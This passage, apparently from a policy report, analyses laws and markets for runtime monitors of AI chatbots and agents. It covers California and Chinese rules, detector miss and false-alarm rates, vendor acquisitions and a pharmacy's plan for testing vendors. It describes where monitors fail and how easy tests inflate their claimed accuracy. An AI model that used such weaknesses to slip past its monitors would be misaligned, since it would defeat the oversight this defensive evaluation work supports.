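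The California law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which could lead operators to validate their detectors. But it doesn't define the phrase, and it limits the annual report to the referral count and the protocols. An operator that has measured its detector's miss rate has no obvious place to report it, unless the rate counts as part of a protocol's description.

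An earlier version of the bill would have collected more information, according to a California Legislature analysis. Operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The second count would have been useful because it concerns the chatbot's outputs, although both counts would have left out anything the detector missed. Operators would also have had to submit to regular audits by an independent third party.

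### Proving that the safeguards work

Lawmakers replaced those third-party audits with self-reporting before the bill passed. A later California Legislature analysis notes that this change, together with new exemptions, reduced support for the bill. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the final law "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. He was campaigning for a stricter bill at the time, but he had a point about evidence, because the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the protocol works.

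Audits returned a year later, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. The law is named Adam's Law after a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes it as the first in the country to require independent child safety audits. The law also requires annual risk assessments and crisis protocols. OpenAI, which the teenager's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

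California has also started to regulate the auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Even an independent auditor can't measure what the companion company's detector misses just by confirming that the company has a written protocol and a working crisis-line notice. Measuring the misses requires labelled conversations that the company hasn't used to tune the detector.

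Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor its performance and adverse effects afterwards, and stop using it if it doesn't comply with the memorandum's minimum practices. Each agency chooses its own metrics and limits.

Bank supervisors have worked this way for much longer. In 2011, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to compare their models' outputs with what actually happened, and to have the models challenged by competent people who had not built them. Comparing outputs with outcomes suits a credit model because the bank eventually learns who defaulted. The companion company rarely learns whether an unflagged user was in danger, so it has to have people read conversations to establish the ground truth.

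In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must show that they comply before selling them, but for most of the listed uses they carry out the assessment themselves.

### China's pass rates

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, is the only one of these texts that sets pass rates for outputs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The prefix "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an early draft of the standard's predecessor as a supporting document for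 the 2023 measures, with more specific and practical requirements.

The standard lists 31 types of risk, including inciting subversion, age discrimination and endangering someone's physical or mental health. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of them. An appendix of reference assessment methods adds two more rates and describes the tests.

| Test | Questions sampled | Required result |
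| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by keywords or classifiers | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% rate applies to the model and not to any monitor, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any further processing. Suppose the companion company's model gives unacceptable answers to 12% of the test questions, and an output monitor blocks 95% of those answers. Users would then receive unacceptable answers to only 0.6% of the test questions, but the model would still fail. Another company's model could pass with 9% unacceptable answers and no output monitor. The rule therefore pushes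 companies to train safer models but gives them little reason to measure how well a monitor works.

The refusal rates also describe the model's behaviour. Pairing the third and fourth tests is still sensible, because a model that refused every question would pass the third and fail the fourth. The 5% limit isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system would have refused. The Chinese test consists of hard negatives, such as acceptable questions about ethnicity, history and China's political system, which are much rarer in ordinary traffic.

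A sample of 300 is also small for a 95% requirement. A model that wrongly answers 15 of the 300 questions passes, but its true refusal rate could plausibly be between about 92% and 97%. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass about one time in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%, the assessor could allow at most 8 wrong answers.

The automated version of the 90% test adds another source of error because it uses detectors to measure the model. If a classifier catches only 60% of unacceptable answers and raises no false alarms, a model whose answers are 15% unacceptable will appear to have only 9% and pass. The human check should expose this if the reviewers are careful.

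The standard specifies the monitor's components instead of its performance. Providers must use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal input, and suspend service to users who enter it repeatedly, with each provider setting the number of attempts it allows. Providers also need monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. The appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classifiers that cover all 31 risks. The assessor interviews the staff and checks that the detection mechanism exists. A keyword library of the required size could easily include twenty spellings of "kill myself" and still miss a suicidal message phrased indirectly, such as one about being gone.

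CSET's introduction to the translation questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### Whether any text sets an error rate for the monitor

None of these texts sets a miss rate or a false positive rate for a runtime monitor, though several contain precise numbers for other things.

| Text | What it requires | Its numbers | What they measure |
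| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, oversight, accuracy, monitoring, incident reports | 6 months; 10 or 15 days | How long logs last and how soon reports arrive |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | None | |
| California, SB 243 | A protocol with crisis referrals | Annual count; $1,000 | Referrals issued; minimum damages |
| New York, AI companions | "Reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal statements | Up to $15,000 a day | The penalty |
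| US agencies, M-25-21 | Testing and monitoring of high-impact AI | None for errors | |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Input detection, monitoring staff | 90%, 95% and 5%; 10,000 keywords | The model's answers and refusals; the size of a word list |

A useless monitor may still be illegal. A regulator or court could decide that a detector with a 60% miss rate is neither "adequate" nor a "reasonable effort". But it would decide this after the fact, probably in a case where someone has been harmed, and the company can't find out in advance what miss rate would be acceptable.

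### For and against a required number

With a numerical requirement, companies would know what they have to achieve, and regulators could check compliance without waiting for someone to be harmed. Companies could also no longer satisfy the law with the cheapest monitor they can find. Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect guard is impossible for some rules defined by meaning, so a law that requires prevention has to allow some errors, and it is more honest to state how many.

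Requiring zero errors also sets a numerical limit, and California rejected such a requirement in 2025. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from anyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the chatbots couldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. No test could have shown compliance, because even 10,000 test conversations without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A company that took the wording literally would therefore have had to exclude minors.

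The main difficulty with requiring a minimum recall above zero is that measured recall depends on the test messages. Suppose the companion company's monitor catches 99% of explicit statements such as "I want to kill myself" but only 40% of veiled ones. If nine in ten test messages are explicit, its recall is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 93%. If half are explicit, it falls to 69.5%. The same monitor could therefore pass or fail a 90% requirement depending on who collected the messages. In practice, auto mode's miss rate was 17% on one set of agent actions and 81% on another.

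Regulators could specify the test messages as well as the required rate. But if they publish the messages, developers will train on them, and if they keep them secret, someone has to maintain and update the collection in every language. A company that builds its own question bank, as Chinese providers can when preparing their assessments, has an incentive to choose easy questions.

If the law set only a minimum recall, the company could reach 100% by attaching the crisis line to every reply. Users would soon stop noticing it, including the few who needed it. Any limit on misses therefore needs a matching limit on false alarms, as in the two Chinese refusal rates. A single statutory rate would also apply both to showing a phone number and to alerting a teenager's parents, although a false alarm does far more damage in the second case.

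Small companies may also have too few violations to test a monitor well. The pharmacy needed 181 confirmed violations to support a claim of recall above 95% while allowing four misses. A new companion service with a few thousand users may not receive that many suicidal messages in a year, and it would need separate samples for each language. It could use a shared test set, but its users may write differently from the people whose messages are in that set.

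These objections are strong against a single fixed rate but much weaker against a duty to measure and disclose error rates, along with where the test messages came from, how many there were, who labelled them and how many the monitor missed. Such a duty would still allow easy tests, but outsiders could see that they were easy. Article 15 already imposes roughly this duty for the accuracy of high-risk systems. California could do the same by adding a few lines to its annual report. Regulators could set minimum rates later, once they knew what ordinary monitors achieve on comparable tests.

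### Measuring misses without reading everyone's conversations

A duty to measure what monitors miss would conflict with data-protection law. Under a sampling plan like the pharmacy's, the companion company's reviewers would read thousands of private conversations about loneliness, sex and family, nearly all from people who were in no danger. In the EU, much of the content of these conversations would count as health or other sensitive data, which companies may process only on narrow grounds.

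The AI Act doesn't relax these rules to help monitoring. The Omnibus confirms that the Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation unaffected, apart from two specific exceptions. One of these, Article 4a, lets providers and deployers use sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The company could perhaps use this exception to test whether its monitor misses more suicidal messages from Turkish speakers than from German speakers. The exception probably wouldn't cover measuring the overall miss rate, because that isn't a search for bias.

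Article 4a's conditions would also complicate an outside audit. The company must first show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough. It must then protect the real data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not give other parties access to the real data. An independent auditor therefore couldn't read the messages under this exception and would need another legal basis, such as the users' explicit consent.

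Requiring consent can bias the sample, because people who agree to let strangers read their conversations may write differently from those who refuse. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from her family seems especially likely to refuse. The Chinese standard creates a similar gap in training data, because users must be able to turn off the use of their messages for training within about four clicks, and providers need separate consent for sensitive personal information. A crisis detector may therefore be trained on too few messages from the people it is most important to identify.

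The company can read less by planting test messages and sampling most heavily just below the threshold, as the pharmacy did, but it still needs some real conversations from every score band.

The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies to the automatic logs of high-risk systems, which needn't contain full conversations. Data-protection law pushes companies to delete personal data they no longer need. After the Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data needed to assess compliance, but the order can't recover conversations the company has already deleted.

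## How output monitoring became a market

A company that needs a monitor can build one, use the filters that come with its model, or buy one from a third party. The third option grew out of tools for ordinary software. Rao and colleagues trace it to DevOps, a way of working that makes automated testing and monitoring part of software development, which the industry was adopting by 2008. MLOps later applied automated monitoring to conventional machine learning. A model that predicts loan defaults produces one number per applicant, so a tool can chart the numbers and eventually compare them with actual repayments. A chatbot produces paragraphs of text, which are harder to chart. Firms have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" for generative systems, but Rao and colleagues think DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of the monitoring that advanced AI needs.

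### From free toolkits to takeovers

Some companies that sell chatbot monitors were founded before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, including CalypsoAI in 2018 and Lakera in 2021. Cisco credits another start-up, Robust Intelligence, with the industry's first "AI Firewall".

Large companies soon gave away much of the basic technology. OpenAI had already offered developers a free moderation service in 2022. Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023, and Meta released the first Llama Guard that December. Microsoft and Amazon added content filters to the cloud services where customers rent models. A start-up selling a general-purpose filter therefore had to compete with products that cost little or nothing.

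From 2024, larger companies, most of them in security, began buying the start-ups.

| Start-up | Buyer | Announced | Price the buyer announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | None |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | None |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | None |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | None |
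| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | None |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | None |

The buyers' announcements confirm all of these deals except SentinelOne's, which SiliconANGLE reported in *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025). Cisco completed its purchase on 24 September 2024, according to an update in its *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025 and made the start-up's technology part of a product called Prisma AIRS (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

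F5's $180 million price for CalypsoAI was less than four and a half times the more than $40 million in venture funding that CalypsoAI had raised, but F5 expected the deal to have no material effect on its revenue or operating results. The Wall Street Journal reported that CrowdStrike would pay $260 million for Pangea, but CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't mention the terms, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025).

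These deals were a small share of the security industry's mergers and acquisitions. Kovacs reports that the trade publication SecurityWeek tracked 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. Sales figures suggest that the market is growing but don't show how large it is. Calcalist's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* reports that SentinelOne's annual recurring revenue from AI security tripled, and describes Prompt Security as one of the fastest-growing parts of that business. Revenue triples more easily from a small base, and SentinelOne's total revenue in the quarter to 31 July 2026 was $292 million.

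Sellers also publish estimates of how many customers still need their products. In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced that 78% of organisations were transforming themselves with AI and only 6% had the guardrails to do so securely. The 6% figure depends heavily on what counts as "securely", and Palo Alto Networks benefits from a low number because it sells guardrails.

Security companies had a practical reason to buy monitors rather than build them, because they already had equipment and software inside their customers' networks. Cisco planned to add Robust Intelligence's checks to existing products that its customers' data already passed through. This history also affected what the monitors look for. Their vendors advertise protection against prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks of confidential data. The pharmacy is mainly worried about a friendly sentence that recommends the wrong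 dose. Such a sentence involves no attacker and leaks nothing, so the pharmacy would still have to add its own rules.

Promptfoo is a different kind of purchase because it is a tool for testing systems before deployment, not a runtime monitor. It began as an open-source framework for testing prompts and models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI (2026) describes it as a tool for finding vulnerabilities during development and planned to build it into Frontier, its platform for business agents. OpenAI, which makes models, thus acquired a tool that outsiders could use to test them. It promised to keep improving the open-source version.

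### Products for agents in 2026

In 2026 Palo Alto Networks also completed its purchase of Portkey, which it presented as a way to secure AI agents. That year, three start-ups launched products for checking what agents write or do.

ZeroDrift checks the messages that agents send to customers. According to Gillin (2026), in *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*, a developer connects the service to the company's policy documents, and a small language model extracts rules from them. The company inspects the rules and chooses which to enforce. The agent's software then sends each message to ZeroDrift before the customer receives it. ZeroDrift returns any violation and its severity, and can supply a compliant replacement, recommend blocking the message or pass it to a person. ZeroDrift built the model that does this by further training an open-source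 model on examples that attorneys had labelled.

Extracting the rules automatically saves the pharmacy some work, but it can lose a condition, as a person can when translating a clause into logic. The pharmacists would have to check, for example, that the extracted version of Clause 2 keeps the exception for leaflets.

Arcjet checks actions as well as text. Its founder, David Mytton, describes harm that builds up over "a series of steps that look perfectly reasonable on their own" (Riley, 2026, *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*). Arcjet links prompts, tool calls and verdicts from separate sessions into one record per agent. It checks each action before it runs, and the application can then stop the action, ask a person to approve it or explain the problem to the agent. A second check examines the result before the agent continues.

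Some of Arcjet's rules are exact, such as a cap on the value of any refund an agent issues, which a company can change without installing a new version of its software. But detecting prompt injection requires judgment, so a buyer needs to know the detector's error rates even if the same product performs both functions.

Pretxt launched in November 2026 with $5 million in initial funding. According to Wheatley (2026), in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, its founders decided against using a second language model as a judge because they consider it slow, expensive and prone to guesswork. They use a "near-deterministic" engine, which should give nearly the same verdict each time it checks the same action, and try to guide a straying agent back to its task instead of blocking it. The company claims to be up to 60 times faster than tools that use model judges, which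 would reduce the four seconds Advani's judge took to about 0.07 seconds at best. That speed would make it practical to check every action, but a fast and consistent detector can still make the same mistake every time.

### What the vendor sells and what it receives

Most of these products take one of four forms, and several vendors combine them.

| Form | How it works | What the vendor can receive | Can it prevent harm? |
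| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Traffic between the application and its models passes through it | Every prompt and answer, if the vendor hosts it | Yes |
| Software library | The check runs inside the customer's application | Possibly nothing | Yes, if the application obeys the verdict |
| Hosted classifier | The application sends each draft to the vendor for a verdict | Every draft sent for checking | Yes, if the application waits |
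| Log analysis | The vendor's software reads records of past activity | The records | Only later harm |

Cisco sells checks that run on the network, much like a gateway. The product inspects inputs and outputs, works with models from any supplier and offers hundreds of ready-made protections that customers can adjust. In 2024 Cisco told customers that buying Robust Intelligence would give it "unparalleled visibility" into all their AI traffic. That visibility helps find unregistered chatbots, but some employees use AI through personal accounts and devices, which participants in NIST's workshops named as a problem for monitoring.

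ZeroDrift's service is a hosted classifier. Gillin reports that it logs the original message, the rule the message broke, the action taken and the final text. If the monitor stops an agent from emailing a customer's medical history, the log still contains that history. ZeroDrift also uses its clients' metadata and decisions to improve its model. The pharmacy would want to know exactly which data this covers before sending any conversation. Learning from these decisions could also make the model less accurate, because it may start to pass messages like those that tired reviewers wrongly cleared.

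Arcjet offers more choice. Platform teams can send it agent activity through monitoring software they already run, without changing any code. According to Riley, some of its controls, including the detection of personal data, run entirely inside the customer's process, so the data never leaves it. Customers can keep audit records in Arcjet's cloud, a private cloud or their own storage. If the pharmacy kept everything on its own machines, it would avoid sharing health data, but it would have to secure and maintain the records itself.

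### One cent per check

ZeroDrift charges one cent per validation. A broker whose agents send 500 emails a day would pay $5 a day. The pharmacy, whose chatbot gives a million answers a day, would pay $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year.

With the 90% recall assumed earlier, the service would catch 90 of the day's 100 violations, at $111 each. At Munigety's assumed cost of $50 per miss, those catches would be worth $4,500, less than half the fee. The service would pay for itself only if an average miss cost more than $111, and false alarms would raise that threshold. A customer this large would probably negotiate a discount, but it would need 55% off to break even at $50 per miss.

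A cascade reduces the bill much more. If the pharmacy ran its own small classifier first and sent only 5.5% of answers to the vendor, it would pay for 55,000 checks, or $550 a day. If the classifier forwarded 95% of violations and the vendor caught 90% of those, the pharmacy would catch between 85 and 86 a day at about $6.40 each, plus the cost of running the classifier. Compared with sending every answer to the vendor, it would miss four or five more violations a day and save $9,450 in daily fees.

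A fee per check also gives the vendor no direct reward for accuracy, since the vendor earns one cent whether its verdict is right or wrong. It earns less if the pharmacy sends it fewer answers, so it has an incentive to keep the number of checks high. A fixed annual fee would remove that incentive but still would not directly reward accuracy.

### Why customers buy a separate monitor

The pharmacy might rent its chatbot from one company and its ordering agent from another. If it relies on their built-in filters, it has two sets of categories, two logs and two thresholds, and neither filter was designed for the pharmacy's four clauses. A separate monitor can apply the same clauses to both systems and keep working if the pharmacy changes supplier. A participant in NIST's workshops likewise wanted a security layer that would work across providers.

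Customers may also want someone other than the model's maker to check the model. F5 quotes the research firm Gartner as arguing that businesses must remain independent of any single model or hosting provider to control costs and preserve trust. F5 had an interest in quoting this because it was buying a company that sells such independence, but the argument is reasonable. A model's maker may be slow to publicise its own model's failures, and its monitor may miss the model's errors if it trained both on similar data.

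A monitor and a chatbot from different companies can still make the same errors, though. ZeroDrift's detector started as an open-source model, and another company's chatbot may have started as the same one. The pharmacy could test for this by checking whether the monitor misses a larger share of bad answers from the pharmacy's chatbot than from pharmacists or other models.

One argument for using the provider's monitor is that the provider has more access to the model. Only the provider can run activation probes on a model that customers rent, while a separate vendor has to pay to process the text again. The provider also knows when it's about to change the model and can retest its monitor first. Outsiders learn of the change later, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that vendors' rapid releases were hard to keep up with.

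Even an independent monitor may depend on the provider for its data. Claude customers can send agent activity to Arcjet in two ways. One is a service run by Anthropic, which decides what the service exposes. The other is the customer's own monitoring software, which can record only the activity that reaches it.

A provider can block requests for weapons much more cheaply than an outsider can, but it has little reason to write a rule about quoting ibuprofen leaflets. The pharmacy could therefore keep the provider's filter for general harms and spend its money on the four clauses. It doesn't have to buy a product to do this, since it can run gpt-oss-safeguard or another open-weight judge on its own machine, so a vendor has to offer more than the detector, such as better labelled examples, reliable connections to many agents or staff who maintain the system.

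### Ninety-eight and ninety-nine percent

Vendors often advertise accuracy with one or two impressive figures. Check Point (2025) announced that Lakera's product had detection rates above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. It did not describe the test, including what the attacks were, how many it used, who labelled them or what threshold it chose. Even with no mistakes, a test would need at least 149 attacks and 598 harmless messages to support the detection and false-positive claims with 95% confidence. Check Point may have used far more.

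How to interpret the 98% also depends on where the test attacks came from. Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick an AI system, and Check Point credits it with more than 80 million attack patterns. These are valuable for training a detector. But if the test attacks came from the same game, the 98% would measure how well the detector handles Gandalf's players, who may attack quite differently from a thief who wants customer records.

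Check Point puts false positives "below 0.5%". At exactly 0.5%, the monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day on the pharmacy's 999,900 acceptable answers while catching 98 violations, a precision of just under 2%. Reviewing every flag at three minutes each would take 43 people. The real rate could be much lower than Check Point's limit. Lakera's detector also mainly detects attacks, so these figures may not apply to medical advice at all, and the pharmacy would have to measure its own.

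CrowdStrike (2025) claimed that Pangea stops prompt injection and related attacks with "up to 99 percent efficacy" in under 30 milliseconds. It attributes the performance figures to internal benchmark tests in a footnote. "Up to" makes 99% the best result, not the average, and CrowdStrike doesn't define efficacy. If it means accuracy on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, the miss rate could be 2% if every error was a missed attack, or the false positive rate could be 2% if every error was a false alarm. A 2% false positive rate would mean about 20,000 false alarms a day on the pharmacy's traffic.

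Cisco's product page for AI Runtime Protection gives no error rates. Cisco promises that the product will scan outputs for sensitive information, hallucinations and other harmful content, which are very different problems. Pattern matching can find most credit card numbers, but the best detectors in Chen and colleagues' comparison made many mistakes on realistic documents. Even a low average error rate across these tasks would be of little use to a customer who needs only one.

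Readers can at least find the weak points in published research. Anthropic published the size and origin of the sample behind auto mode's 17% miss rate, so outsiders can judge how far to trust it. That miss rate amounts to an admitted recall of 83%, which looks poor beside a claim of "above 98 percent", although nobody can tell from the two figures which product would do better on the same cases. As long as buyers compare headline figures, vendors have a reason to publish results from easy tests.

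Several vendors sell both monitors and tools for testing AI systems. CRN's *Check Point To Buy AI Cybersecurity Startup Lakera* (2025) lists Lakera Red for assessment before deployment and Lakera Guard for use afterwards. Cisco's validation tool finds a model's vulnerabilities, and its runtime product configures guardrails to address them. This is a sensible way to build a monitor because the guardrails target the model's actual weaknesses. But if the customer reruns the same tool to confirm that the guardrails work, it is testing them on the kinds of attack they were built to stop. Apollo Research avoided this problem when testing auto mode by keeping a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received.

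### "Has anyone assessed them?"

A participant in NIST's 2025 workshops asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available, and then, "Has anyone assessed them?" Rao and colleagues record the question as one sign that participants lacked already vetted tools or didn't know how to find them. They also note that the market for monitoring tools is expanding quickly. NIST's report cites several commercial and open-source products but states that naming a product does not imply that NIST recommends it or considers it the best available.

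One obstacle is that customers measure different things. Another participant said that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build a common monitoring platform. Anyone who tried to rank the products would face the same problem. If a laboratory measured how well ten monitors detect published jailbreaks, the pharmacy would still not know which one recognises a disguised dose.

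A certificate would help only if it were based on measured errors. To answer the participant's question, it would have to state the version, the threshold, both error rates and the source of the test cases. California's new framework for AI audits might eventually produce reports with this information, if the standards for auditors require error testing.

A contract can also shift some of the risk to the vendor, depending on what it promises. If a vendor refunded its one-cent fee for each violation it missed, the pharmacy would get back ten cents for a day's ten misses, while those misses would cost $500 under Munigety's assumption. A serious guarantee would specify a minimum recall, a limit on false alarms, a method for measuring both and a payment tied to the harm. Insurers would face the same measurement problem, because they can't easily decide how much a monitor should reduce a premium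 without knowing its miss rate.

For now, the pharmacy's best evidence would come from its own trial. It has already planned a test with 181 violations and 18,300 acceptable answers. At one cent per check, running all 18,481 through ZeroDrift's service would cost about $185. If the false positive rate were 0.5%, the monitor would flag about 92 of the acceptable answers, which a pharmacist could read in under five hours. Collecting and confirming the violations is the expensive part, but the pharmacy has to do it only once because it can use the same cases to compare every vendor on its list.

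The pharmacy should send vendors only the drafts and their context, without the correct labels, and bar each vendor by contract from training on this material. It should also hold back some cases to retest the winner, because the top score will be partly luck. Losing vendors should agree to delete the conversations.

The trial's results apply only to the version the pharmacy tested. ZeroDrift launched its service with Anchor 3.0-Preview, and a model labelled as a preview is likely to change. The contract should require the vendor to announce every new version in advance and keep the old one available until the pharmacy has rerun its test. If the vendor can't promise this, the pharmacy can still plant its 20 violations a day and watch for a sudden drop in the number caught.
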